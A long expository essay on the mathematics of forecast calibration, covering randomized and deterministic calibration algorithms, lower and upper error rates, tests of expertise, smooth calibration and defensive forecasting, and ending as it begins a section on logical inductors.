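This does not contradict the 1982 theorem, because that theorem is about the forecaster's own probabilities, and the forecaster, like any predictor, gives probability zero to the sequence designed to defeat it. If the weather follows $\Pi$, or a model to which a Bayesian's prior gives proper weight, the forecasts will almost certainly be calibrated, but the theorem does not guarantee that the weather does so.

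Whether such failures are rare depends on how rarity is defined. Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecaster is miscalibrated on uncountably many sequences, and that there are uncountably many sequences on which all computable forecasters are miscalibrated. Dawid replied that every computable Bayesian gives this second set of sequences probability zero, so in one sense it is sparse. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot responds with a game in which two players build an infinite weather record by taking turns adding a finite stretch of days of any length. One player wants the forecaster to be calibrated. The other contradicts the forecast every day until the gap in one of the two classes reaches 25 percentage points, then ends the turn. This is always possible because a long enough run of contradicted forecasts outweighs everything before it. A gap of that size therefore recurs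 infinitely often, however the first player responds.

Topologists call a set of sequences *meagre*, or negligible, if the second player can always keep the record out of it. The set of sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated is therefore meagre. A countable union of meagre sets is also meagre, and there are only countably many computable forecasters, so no computable forecaster is calibrated on a typical sequence, meaning one outside this meagre union. Belot concludes that Bayesians are certain they will succeed at a task at which they typically fail.

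This result depends heavily on what "typically" means. In the same game, the second player could add long runs of wet days and then long runs of dry ones, so that the overall share of wet days never settles. Sequences with a stable frequency are thus meagre too, although a fair coin produces one with probability 1. Belot's theorem does undercut the idea that miscalibration is a freak event among all conceivable sequences, but it gives no reason to expect miscalibration from any particular source of weather.

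### One strategy against every kind of weather

All these failures require a forecaster whose next forecast is determined by the past record. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated on any sequence. Even if nature knows the forecaster's program and all earlier forecasts, and chooses each day's weather accordingly, the calibration score in the long run comes as close to zero as desired, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The result first appeared in a 1991 technical report and took seven years to reach a journal because many editors rejected it without review, saying it could not be true.

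The game theorist Sergiu Hart thought of the shortest proof in 1995, at a lecture by Foster, and wrote it out in full in *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022). The proof first makes the game finite by fixing the number of days $T$ and allowing only $N$ evenly spaced forecasts. With $N = 10$, these are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. Every probability is then within $1/(2N)$ of an allowed forecast. At the end of the game, the forecaster's penalty is the calibration score.

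Now consider an easy case, in which Nature has to reveal its strategy in advance. The strategy may involve chance and may react to earlier forecasts, but on each evening the forecaster can work out the probability of rain that it implies, and publish the nearest allowed value. Two errors remain. Rounding contributes at most $1/(2N)$ to the score. The other error is luck, since an event with a known probability rarely occurs exactly as often as expected. Over $n$ days with the same forecast, the number of wet days typically misses its expected value by no more than about $\tfrac12\sqrt{n}$. Luck does the most damage when the $T$ days are spread evenly over all $N$ forecasts, and adding up the misses gives

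$$\mathbb{E}[K_T] \;\le\; \frac{1}{2N} + \frac12\sqrt{\frac{N}{T}}.$$

With $T = N^3$, both terms equal $1/(2N)$ and the expected score is at most $1/N$. This bound is 10 percentage points after a thousand days and 1 point after a million days, which is more than 2,700 years of daily forecasts.

The last step removes the assumption that Nature moves first. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who knows the opponent's probabilities can always find a reply that at least breaks even on average. No fixed move does this against every opponent, but choosing each move with probability 1/3 does. Having a reply to each opponent does not logically guarantee a single strategy that works against all of them, but John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that one always exists in a finite two-player game with random choices. So if the forecaster has a reply to every strategy of Nature's that keeps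 the expected score at or below $1/N$, a single randomized strategy keeps it there against all of them, and the forecaster no longer needs to know Nature's plans. By playing a series of such games, each longer and on a finer grid, the forecaster can drive the score towards zero.

The theorem doesn't specify the minimax strategy, and searching for it directly is infeasible. It is a probability distribution over all deterministic strategies, each of which specifies a forecast for every possible record. In their survey *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) calculate that with 11 allowed forecasts and only ten days, there are $11^{1023}$ deterministic strategies, a number with more than a thousand digits.

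### Randomizing the last digit

*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a method that needs only pencil, paper and a source of random numbers. The forecaster divides the range from 0 to 1 into $m$ equal intervals and uses their midpoints as forecasts. For each forecast, the forecaster counts the days it was used and how many of them were wet. Each evening, the forecaster follows these steps.

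1. If the share of wet days for some forecast lies inside that forecast's interval, publish that forecast. A forecast that has no days yet also qualifies.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts such that it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. Choose between them at random.

Step 2 is always possible. The share of wet days cannot be too low for the bottom interval, which starts at 0, or too high for the top one, which ends at 1. So if no forecast qualifies under step 1, the bottom forecast has had too much rain and the top forecast too little. Going up from the bottom, there must then be a forecast with too much rain directly below one with too little.

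Let $E$ be the number of wet days beyond the upper edge of the lower forecast's interval, and $D$ the number of wet days by which the higher forecast falls short of the lower edge of its own interval. The method publishes the higher forecast with probability $E/(E+D)$ and the lower one with probability $D/(E+D)$.

When $m = 2$, the only forecasts are 25% and 75%, and the edge between them is 50%. Suppose 36 of the 60 days given 25% were wet, where at most 30 were acceptable, and 16 of the 40 days given 75% were wet, where at least 20 were needed. The excess is then $E = 6$ and the shortfall is $D = 4$, and the forecaster publishes 75% with probability 0.6 and 25% otherwise. If it rains, $D$ falls to 3.5 with probability 0.6, and $E$ rises to 6.5 with probability 0.4. On average, this raises the sum of squares $E^2 + D^2$, now 52, by 0.25. The average increase is the same if it stays dry.

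The sum of squared errors over all forecasts grows by at most 1 a day on average, whatever the weather. After $T$ days the errors are therefore of order $\sqrt{T}$, which is negligible compared with $T$. Foster derives this from David Blackwell's 1956 theorem about repeated games with several payoffs at once. The remaining error comes from the width of the intervals and is at most $1/(2m)$.

With $m = 100$, the two candidates might be 49.5% and 50.5%. Everyone may know them, and the random choice hides only which one the forecaster will announce.

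### How fast the error falls

Researchers usually state the rates in terms of the cumulative error, which is $T$ times the calibration score. As Zhang (2026) explains in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, the classical rate comes from balancing two sources of error. A grid of $m$ forecasts produces an error of about $T/m$ from rounding and about $\sqrt{mT}$ from chance. A finer grid reduces the rounding error but leaves fewer days per forecast, which increases the error from chance. Choosing $m \approx T^{1/3}$ minimizes the total, which is then of order $T^{2/3}$.

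For more than two decades, nobody could improve this exponent or prove it was the best possible. If a fair coin decides the weather, any forecaster will have an error of order $\sqrt{T}$. This was the best known lower bound until 2021, when Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised it to $T^{0.528}$ by reducing the problem to a game with plus and minus signs. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues improved both the upper and lower bounds with a variant of this game in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024).

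In their variant, one player points to an empty cell in a row, and the other writes a plus or a minus there. The second player may also erase minuses to the left of that cell and pluses to the right. The first player wants many signs to survive, and the second wants few. A plus marks a forecast after which it has rained too often. If the chance of rain tonight is lower than that forecast, the forecaster can publish it anyway and reduce the excess, which is why pluses to the right can be erased. Minuses to the left can be erased for the opposite reason. Dagan and colleagues found a way of writing signs that leaves fewer than a constant fraction of them in a long row, which gives a forecaster an error of order $T^{2/3 - \varepsilon}$ for some tiny, unspecified $\varepsilon$. They also raised the lower bound to $T^{0.54389}$. The weather that forces this error can be chosen before the first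 day, so some of the error remains even when nothing reacts to the forecasts.

The improved forecaster of 2024 again came from a minimax argument, which gave no practical procedure. In July 2026, Zhang supplied one whose running time grows roughly as $T^{3.5}$. In October, Dai and Fishelson gave an exponent of 0.662942288, the first explicit one below 2/3. For a million days, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the upper bound on the error from 10,000 to about 9,500, while the lower bound is about 1,800. The true exponent lies somewhere between those of the two bounds, whereas for smoothed tests Ji and Gu showed in November 2026 that it is 1/2.

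### What the coin has to hide

These guarantees hold only if Nature settles the weather before it learns the forecaster's draw. Foster's method hides only which of two adjacent forecasts is drawn, but in the rain town that is enough to decide the weather, because the threshold of 50% lies between them. If the office publishes its draw in the evening, every day given 49.5% is wet and every day given 50.5% is dry. The score is then close to 0.5, as it was without the coin.

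Randomizing therefore works when the environment can react to the forecaster's program but not to the forecasts themselves. An office could meet this condition by sealing its forecast in an envelope until the next night, or by forecasting an election after the polls have closed. Randomizing fails when the environment can react to the forecasts, as when depositors read a forecast of a bank run and then decide whether to withdraw their money.

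Even when nature can't see the forecaster's random draw, widely spaced forecast values limit how accurate the forecasts can be. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, assumes that the forecaster always draws from a finite set of values whose spacing stays above some fixed $\Delta$ in the long run. Nature sees the probabilities but not the draw. It makes the day dry if the forecaster is more likely than not to announce 50% or more, and wet otherwise. For at least one of the two classes of days, the accumulated difference between outcomes and forecasts, divided by the total number of days, then keeps returning to about $\Delta/4$ or higher.

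For forecasts one percentage point apart, that is a quarter of a point. This is consistent with Foster's guarantee, which allows an error of half a point for 100 intervals. V'yugin's result matters for a forecaster who wants the error to vanish, because that requires finer and finer grids. If forecasts had to be whole percentages, the forecaster could not make the grid finer than one point.

### Betting against a hidden draw

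Besides checking calibration, we can test a forecaster by betting against the forecasts. In *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, Vovk and Shafer (2005) return to the gambler Skeptic, who now refutes the forecasts by becoming infinitely rich. Skeptic must again announce a betting rule before seeing the price, but the rule may now change abruptly as the price changes, for example from buying below 50% to selling above it, so the forecaster has to randomize. The forecaster announces a probability distribution over prices, Nature chooses the weather, and only then does a random number generator draw the price.

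If the forecaster knew the probability of rain on a given day, setting the price equal to it would make Skeptic's expected gain zero. By the minimax argument, some way of randomizing that day's price therefore keeps the expected gain as close to zero as desired, whether or not it rains. The forecaster can allow Skeptic an expected gain of at most $\varepsilon/2$ on the first day, $\varepsilon/4$ on the second, and so on, for a total of at most $\varepsilon$.

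Suppose Skeptic buys 100 tickets if the price is below 50% and sells 100 otherwise, and the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 49.9% and 50.1%. If it rains, Skeptic gains 50.1 units at the lower price or loses 49.9 at the higher one. If it stays dry, Skeptic loses 49.9 at the lower price or gains 50.1 at the higher one. The average gain is 0.1 in either case, and a finer grid of prices would make it smaller. On a fixed grid, Skeptic would have this small advantage every day, and V'yugin uses it to make Skeptic's capital grow without limit.

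Skeptic could still have a lucky streak with an expected gain near zero. The forecaster therefore places imaginary bets against the random number generator, starting with one unit of capital, as Skeptic does. Vovk and Shafer show that Skeptic's capital never exceeds $1 + \varepsilon$ times the capital in this imaginary account. Skeptic can become rich only if the imaginary account also grows large, which would mean that the random numbers were not properly random.

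A single Skeptic can combine many tests by splitting the initial capital among several betting strategies, or even countably many. The combined strategy becomes infinitely rich whenever one of its parts does. So a forecaster who knows the list of tests can pass all of them at once, including tests of finer properties than calibration, such as how fast frequencies converge.

### Passing without knowing anything

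A forecaster who can pass the calibration test on every sequence needs no knowledge of the weather. Vovk and Shafer admit that such forecasts might better be called descriptions of the past, since the forecaster just looks at where Skeptic is about to profit and moves the price accordingly. An employer hiring a meteorologist therefore can't tell from a good calibration record whether the candidate knows any meteorology.

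A more demanding test checks calibration separately on certain days, such as even-numbered days or days after rain. It would expose a constant forecast of 50% on alternating weather, since it never rains two days running. In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a randomized forecaster can pass any countable collection of such checks, including every check that a computer program can carry out. Such a forecaster starts out ignorant but has to learn any regularity that the checks would reveal, including the alternation. Even then, the forecasts are guaranteed only to fit the past eventually, with no date by which they will predict the future well.

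Sandroni showed in the same year that a forecaster who knows nothing about the source can pass other tests besides calibration. His theorem covers any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and that passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are, with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. For each such test, some randomized forecaster with no knowledge of the source passes with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ on every sequence. The proof is another minimax argument. A forecaster who knew Nature's strategy could pass by reporting the true probabilities, so some randomized strategy also passes without that knowledge. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this if the forecaster knows which tests are possible, because a random choice among tests that meet the theorem's conditions also meets them.

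Foster and Vohra review the attempts to get around this theorem, each of which gives up one of its assumptions. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg dropped the deadline and let the test use the forecaster's whole program, including the forecasts it would have made in weather that never occurred. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni then constructed a test of this kind that rejects forecasters after finitely many days and that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. That number of days depends on the forecaster and may be extremely large. They also proved that ignorant forecasters can pass if the test may use only the forecasts actually made.

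Limits on computing power are more promising. Lance Fortnow and Vohra describe a simple test that treats the weather record as a large number followed by a list of its factors. Forecasters fail if a correct list appears and they did not give it high probability. A source that has the factors can easily produce such records, but an ignorant forecaster could always pass only by being able to factor large numbers, and no efficient way to do this on ordinary computers is publicly known. The minimax strategy still exists, but computing its forecasts takes too long. This reply seems strong because real forecasters have deadlines, but it shows only that some tests are hard to cheat, not that the usual ones are.

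The employer could also compare two forecasters. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved that if one of them knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison of their records can identify the informed one within a fixed time. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if neither knows the probabilities, both can still pass the comparison with false forecasts, so it can show which forecaster is better without showing whether either is good.

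The Brier score, a scoring rule that averages the squared difference between forecast and outcome, is the sum of a calibration part and a *refinement* part, which measures how well the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. If wet and dry days alternate, a constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, all of it from poor refinement. An expert who says 80% before every wet day and 20% before every dry day has a score of 0.04, all of it from poor calibration. The expert's forecasts are clearly more useful, even though they fail the calibration test.

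Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, discuss a simple procedure that gets the benefit of both. Each evening it looks up the past days for which the expert gave the same forecast as tonight and publishes the share that were wet. In this example, the forecasts soon become 100% and 0%. The procedure corrects the expert's numbers but relies on the expert to tell wet days from dry ones, so it is only as informative as the expert.

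Calibration also has practical value. Foster and Hart consider people who treat each forecast as the true probability and choose the action that is best for them on that basis. If the forecasts are calibrated, none of these people could have done noticeably better in the long run by consistently responding to some forecast value with a different action. This guarantee holds for all bounded payoffs at once, but it is modest, since even a constant forecast of 50% satisfies it when rainy and dry days alternate.

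## Forecasts announced in advance and judged by smoothed tests

The office can't pass the calibration test in the rain town if it publishes its forecasts, even if it randomizes. But the test is stricter than most people would want, because it treats 29.99% and 30.01% as unrelated forecasts. If the test instead judges such close forecasts together, a forecaster can pass it in any town without randomizing, even when every forecast is announced in advance.

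### A test that jumps

Suppose an office says 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are wet, and 29.99% on another 100 days, of which 80 are wet. Foster and Hart use these figures to show how fussy exact calibration is. The shares of wet days are 5% and 80%, so the calibration score is

$$\tfrac{200}{300}\,|0.05 - 0.3001| + \tfrac{100}{300}\,|0.80 - 0.2999| \approx 0.333.$$

Yet 90 of the 300 days were wet, which is exactly 30%. If the office had rounded every forecast to 30%, its score would have been zero. Changing each forecast by a hundredth of a percentage point moves the score by 33 points, however much data there is, so the score is a discontinuous function of the forecasts.

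*Smooth calibration* removes the jump by letting days with nearby forecasts count too. One way to weight them is the tent function,

$$\Lambda(c', c) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|c' - c|}{\delta}\right),$$

which equals 1 when the two forecasts are the same and falls in a straight line to 0 when they are $\delta$ apart. For each day $t$, the examiner averages the errors $x_s - p_s$ of all days, giving day $s$ the weight $\Lambda(p_s, p_t)$. The smoothed score is the average size of these results:

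$$K_T^\Lambda = \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T \left| \frac{\sum_s \Lambda(p_s, p_t)\,(x_s - p_s)}{\sum_s \Lambda(p_s, p_t)} \right|.$$

With $\delta$ equal to one percentage point, the smoothed test gives days with a forecast of 29.99% a weight of 0.98 when it evaluates the forecast of 30.01%, and vice versa. The weighted share of wet days around 30.01% is $(10 + 0.98 \times 80)/(200 + 0.98 \times 100)$, or 29.7%. Around 29.99%, it is 30.3%. Smoothing therefore lowers the score from 33 percentage points to about a third of a point.

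Other smoothing functions also work if their slope never exceeds some limit $L$, which is $1/\delta$ for the tent. Foster and Hart prove that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$ and every limit $L$, some deterministic forecaster keeps the smoothed score at or below $\varepsilon$ from a certain day on. This holds for every smoothing function within the limit and for any weather, including weather that depends on the forecast just published. The forecaster chooses from a finite grid of forecasts and remembers only a fixed number of recent days.

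Sham Kakade and Dean Foster had already proved in 2004 that a deterministic forecaster can achieve *weak calibration*, which requires the average of $w(p_t)(x_t - p_t)$ to be close to zero for every function $w$ that takes values between 0 and 1 and has a limited slope. Foster and Hart show that weak and smooth calibration are equivalent, apart from the constants. Their forecaster runs a regression that predicts the weather from the forecast itself. Each evening it looks for a forecast that the regression returns unchanged, which exists because the regression's output varies continuously with its input. The regression gives old days little weight, so the forecaster can discard them with almost no effect.

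An office forecasting for the rain town can pass the smoothed test by announcing 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. Odd days are dry and even days are wet, so the exact calibration score is 0.5001, slightly worse than for a constant 50% forecast. But with a one-point tent, the smoothed score is only about half a percentage point, because half the days with forecasts near 50% are wet.

A tent that reaches only 0.02 points would separate the two forecasts again and restore the score of 0.5001, so the office has to know beforehand how sharp the test will be. In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart remove this requirement. They let a forecast count partly towards several bins. For example, a forecast of 32% might count four-fifths towards a 30% bin and one-fifth towards a 40% bin. A single deterministic forecaster can drive the score to zero for every such division into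 bins, as long as the fractions vary continuously with the forecast. However, no single time limit applies to all divisions, and sharper ones may take longer.

### The algorithm

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer's forecaster, which stops a continuous Skeptic from making money, also leads to a practical method of smooth calibration. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives a version that can be written in a few lines of code.

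The forecaster starts with a list of tests. Each test is a continuous function $\phi_j(p)$ that determines how much a day with forecast $p$ counts. For each test the forecaster keeps an account of past errors,

$$A_j = \sum_{s<t} \phi_j(p_s)\,(x_s - p_s).$$

A positive account means that there has been too much rain on the days that this test counts. The forecaster then combines the accounts into a running error function,

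$$S_t(p) = \sum_j \phi_j(p)\,A_j,$$

which is positive if days with forecasts similar to $p$ have been wetter than forecast and negative if they have been drier. Each evening the forecaster does the following.

1. If $S_t(0) \le 0$, publish 0.
2. Otherwise, if $S_t(1) \ge 0$, publish 1.
3. Otherwise, $S_t$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Since it is continuous, it equals zero somewhere in between. Find such a point by repeatedly halving the interval, and publish it.

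In all three cases, $(x_t - p_t)\,S_t(p_t) \le 0$ whether or not it rains. At a forecast of 0, the error cannot be negative and $S_t$ is not positive. At a forecast of 1, both signs are reversed. At a root of $S_t$, the product is zero.

This inequality is all the proof needs. Let $Q_t$ be the sum of the squares of the accounts after day $t$. On day $t$, each account changes by $\phi_j(p_t)(x_t - p_t)$, so

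$$Q_t = Q_{t-1} + 2\,(x_t - p_t)\,S_t(p_t) + (x_t - p_t)^2 \sum_j \phi_j(p_t)^2.$$

The middle term is never positive. If $\sum_j \phi_j(p)^2$ is at most $M^2$ for every forecast, the last term is at most $M^2$. Therefore $Q_T \le M^2 T$, every account stays within $M\sqrt{T}$ of zero, and the average error on every test is at most $M/\sqrt{T}$. With $M = 1$, this bound is one percentage point after 10,000 days.

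Only step 3 relies on continuity, and it requires the tests to be continuous but not the environment. The forecaster builds $S_t$ from the tests and the past record without using the town's reaction function, so that function may jump, have no fixed point or change every day. The weather may also depend on the published forecast, because the inequality holds for both outcomes.

In betting terms, $S_t(p)$ is the number of tickets Skeptic would buy at price $p$, and step 3 finds a price at which Skeptic buys none. According to *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Takemura first proved the betting version in 2004, and its forerunner was Leonid Levin's lemma about tests of randomness. Vovk and colleagues named one version of the algorithm K29 after Andrei Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the weak law of large numbers. Kolmogorov also expanded a square, and his cross terms vanished because the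 random errors were uncorrelated. The defensive forecaster assumes nothing about randomness and instead picks a forecast that makes the cross term zero or negative.

Vovk and colleagues tried K29 on 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. On the coin tosses, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule. When the zeros began, K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly. Laplace's rule weights all bits equally, so after the 1,000 zeros it would still put the probability of a 1 at about 25%. When the ones began, K29's forecasts rose again but paused for a while near 50%.

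The list of tests can be infinite, because the algorithm needs only the sum $k(p, q) = \sum_j \phi_j(p)\phi_j(q)$, which sometimes has a simple formula. Perdomo and Recht use a formula of Vovk's to cover every test whose slope is at most 1, with an average error below $2/\sqrt{T}$. Sharper tests have weaker guarantees. For a tent that reaches one percentage point to each side, their formulas give a bound of about $16/\sqrt{T}$, which takes 2.7 million days, or about 7,300 years, to fall below one percentage point.

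### Two runs in the rain town

The forecasts depend heavily on which tests are on the list. Suppose the only test counts every day equally, so that $\phi(p) = 1$. Then $S_t$ is the number of wet days minus the sum of the forecasts. This quantity is the same for every $p$, so the office never reaches step 3 and always publishes 0 or 1.

Now suppose the list contains two tests, one for low forecasts with $\phi_1(p) = 1 - p$ and one for high forecasts with $\phi_2(p) = p$. A forecast of 30% has weight 0.7 in the low test and 0.3 in the high test. The two offices start as follows.

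| Day | Forecast, average tested | Weather | Forecast, low and high tested | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | wet | 0% | wet |
| 2 | 100% | dry | 100% | dry |
| 3 | 0% | wet | 50% | dry |
| 4 | 100% | dry | 37.5% | wet |
| 5 | 0% | wet | 52.9% | dry |
| 6 | 100% | dry | 40.8% | wet |
| 7 | 0% | wet | 54.1% | dry |
| 8 | 100% | dry | 42.5% | wet |

The office that tests only the average is as wrong as possible every day, and its exact calibration score is 1, the worst possible. But after any even number of days, its average forecast and the share of wet days are both 50%, so it passes its own test perfectly. Perdomo and Recht point out that, in any town, this forecaster repeats the previous day's weather after its opening 0. As a result, after $T$ days its average forecast differs from the share of wet days by at most $1/T$.

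At the other office, errors at low forecasts cannot cancel errors at high ones. After three days, its low account is 0.75 and its high account is −1.25. Its error function is $S_4(p) = 0.75(1-p) - 1.25p$, which is zero at 37.5%, the fourth day's forecast. Rain then increases both accounts and raises the next forecast to 52.9%. As the accounts grow, each day moves the root less. The forecasts are between two and three points from 50% after 100 days and about a quarter of a point from it after 10,000 days, still alternating between the two sides.

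Vovk and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a much longer list of tests, including arbitrarily narrow ones around every forecast level. In the rain town, the forecasts tend to 50%. An observer who can read them only to a fixed number of decimals never finds them miscalibrated, even though each one is wrong by at least 50 points.

### Finding fixed points

When the reaction function $g$ is continuous, Foster and Hart conclude that a smoothly calibrated forecaster must make most forecasts close to fixed points of $g$. On days with forecasts near $p$, the chance of rain is near $g(p)$, so over many such days the share of wet ones will also be near $g(p)$. Calibration requires this share to be near $p$, so $g(p)$ must be near $p$. In the town with $g(p) = 0.8 - 0.6p$, almost all forecasts would end up close to 50%, even if the office did not know $g$. In the bank example, with fixed points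 at 10%, 60% and 90%, the theorem does not determine which of them the forecasts will approach.

For a yes-or-no event, finding the forecast takes little computation. Twenty halvings locate a root to within a millionth, and with $d$ tests each halving takes about $d$ multiplications. With three or more possible outcomes, there is no interval to halve, but Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues prove in *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* that a forecaster can still keep any continuous Skeptic from making money.

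Finding the right forecast is likely to be hard, however, because a forecaster who is smoothly calibrated against every continuous reaction function can find approximate fixed points of any such function. Finding these points belongs to PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient general method. Finding a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player of a game can gain by changing strategy alone, belongs to the same class.

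Foster and Hart show how a forecaster would find an approximate Nash equilibrium. Every player receives the same public forecast of what all the players will do, and each chooses a nearly best reply that varies continuously with the forecast. If the forecast is close to a fixed point, the players do roughly what it predicts, so each replies nearly optimally to the others and play is close to a Nash equilibrium. This happens in most rounds. In 2012, Elad Hazan and Kakade showed that an efficient weakly calibrated forecaster would yield an efficient way to compute approximate equilibria, which most experts think is unlikely to exist. A forecaster who can hide a random draw needs only a minimax strategy for each forecast, which is much easier to compute.

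### Publishing two forecasts

Gupta and Ramdas keep the ordinary calibration test but let the office publish two neighbouring forecasts, such as 45% and 55%. A rainy day counts towards the higher forecast and a dry day towards the lower one.

Their method differs from Foster's randomized one in a single step. When no forecast's share of wet days lies within its interval, Foster's forecaster tosses a biased coin to choose between two neighbouring forecasts, but Gupta and Ramdas's publishes both. Either outcome then improves the record, because rain raises the higher forecast's share of wet days, which was too low, and a dry day reduces the lower forecast's share, which was too high.

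With $m$ evenly spaced forecasts, the calibration error after $T$ days exceeds half the spacing by at most $m/T$, which is one percentage point for ten forecasts and 1,000 days. Gupta and Ramdas prove that in the ordinary game, where the forecaster publishes a single randomized forecast, Nature can force an excess of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks more slowly.

In one version of the rain town, the possible forecasts are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and the town treats the pair 45% and 55% as 50%. The office first tries each forecast once and finds all of them wrong. It then publishes the pair, and the town stays dry, so the day counts towards 45%. That forecast now has one wet day out of two, which is just within its interval, so the office publishes it alone. It rains, and the office returns to the pair. From then on the two announcements alternate, and about half the days that count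 towards 45% are wet. The error is five points, the most that the spacing allows.

Gupta and Ramdas argue that a layperson learns almost as much from "45% to 55%" as from "50%". They also compare the two forecasts to a bookmaker's slightly different prices for buying and selling the same ticket. These seem fair descriptions of the announcement, but the scoring is generous because it always uses whichever forecast turned out closer.

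Smoothing and randomizing are also closely related. Perdomo and Recht compute a deterministic forecast and then round it at random to a grid. On a grid of five-point steps, 89% becomes 90% with probability 0.8 and 85% with probability 0.2. The chance of publishing 90% is then a tent function of the original forecast. On average, an exact test of the rounded forecasts is therefore a smoothed test of the original ones. The rounded forecasts pass the exact test if the weather cannot depend on the random draw. Vovk's *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) similarly derives the randomized method from the continuous one by spreading Skeptic's bets over nearby prices. Conversely, Foster and Hart note that Foster's randomized forecaster passes the smoothed test even if its draw is known before the outcome, because the two forecasts it chooses between are so close together.

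### The bettor who reads the fourth decimal

When an office alternates between 0.5001 and 0.4999, a bettor who reads the fourth decimal can buy tickets on the days with the lower price and sell tickets on the days with the higher one, gaining 0.5001 per ticket every day. A bettor who reads only two decimals sees a price of 0.50 every day and can't tell when to buy or sell.

Even that bettor might notice that wet and dry days alternate. The office can respond by adding tests that count only days after rain or only days after dry weather. In the long run, about half of each kind would then be wet. But it cannot add a test for the bettor who reads the fourth decimal, because that bettor switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50%, so $S_t$ would no longer have to pass through zero. Logical inductors depend on the same restriction, since their traders' orders must also change continuously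 with the price.

In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart argue that people who use forecasts lose very little when the calibration test is smoothed. Suppose a traveller carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70%. At 69.99% or 70.01%, the expected costs of taking it and leaving it are almost equal, so the traveller could choose at random, with the probability of taking it rising gradually from 0 to 1 as the forecast rises through that range. Someone who acts this way needs only the approximate value of the forecast, so smooth calibration is sufficient, and it can still be achieved when forecasts are announced in advance.

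Calibration also allows one team to make forecasts and another to act on them. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was not calibrated, so the purchasing team had learned to order more than it suggested. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced it, the retailer lost money until the team stopped ordering extra.

The argument depends on the gradual response. In the rain town, a resident who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% will carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one. This resident expects to choose wrongly about half the time but does so every time. The problem doesn't arise for a resident whose threshold is 20% or 70%, or for one who moves gradually from leaving the umbrella to taking it as the forecast rises from 49% to 51%.

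Perdomo and Recht describe the same guarantee less flatteringly, comparing the method to bookkeeping because it only corrects past mistakes. Foster and Hart themselves suggest that "backcasting" would be a better name than forecasting. The algorithm ensures that no test on the list can distinguish the actual record from one in which each day's weather was decided by tossing a coin with the published probability.

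Useless forecasts can pass poorly chosen tests. Suppose the office must name a temperature each evening so that the next day's maximum stays below it on 90% of days. It can name 1,000 degrees on nine days out of ten and −1,000 degrees on the tenth. Perdomo and Recht show that defensive forecasting does essentially this if the overall percentage is the only test, and that it needs no temperature measurements to do so. They conclude that a guarantee is only as meaningful as the tests and rivals it refers to, and that no algorithm can guarantee that the future will resemble the past.

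This criticism is convincing when the forecast doesn't affect the weather, because a meteorologist could then do much better than an office that relies only on bookkeeping. It is weaker in the rain town, where even an office that knew the town's rule perfectly could not publish a forecast with an error below 50 points. Forecasts close to 50% keep the error near that minimum, and the bookkeeping method finds them without knowing the rule. When reactions are milder, the method finds forecasts that remain correct after publication. Perdomo has since applied it to learning from data that forecasts have influenced.

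But the forecasts also change how often it rains. A constant forecast of 50% keeps the town dry, so it would fail even the smoothed test. To pass, the office has to publish a slightly lower forecast on about half the evenings, and it rains the day after each of those evenings.

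## Logical inductors and the sentence about its own price

The rain town's problem can also arise in pure mathematics, without an opponent. Suppose a program publishes probabilities for mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will print. One statement can be about the program's own output, such as "today's probability for this statement is below 50%." The statement is true if the program publishes 40% and false if it publishes 60%. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a computable algorithm that handles such statements along with ordinary ones. Any forecaster that meets the paper's standard is called a *logical inductor*.

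### Prices for mathematical sentences

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms, and the laws of probability require at least as much confidence in it as in 1 + 1 = 2. Yet someone who hasn't computed the digit could reasonably give a 7 a probability of 10%. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one way for an agent to assign something like probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or disproved.

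Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as a price. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10%. A theorem prover, which they call the *deductive process*, slowly extends a list of proved sentences. On day $n$ the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. The inductor must assign accurate prices to sentences before the prover reaches them.

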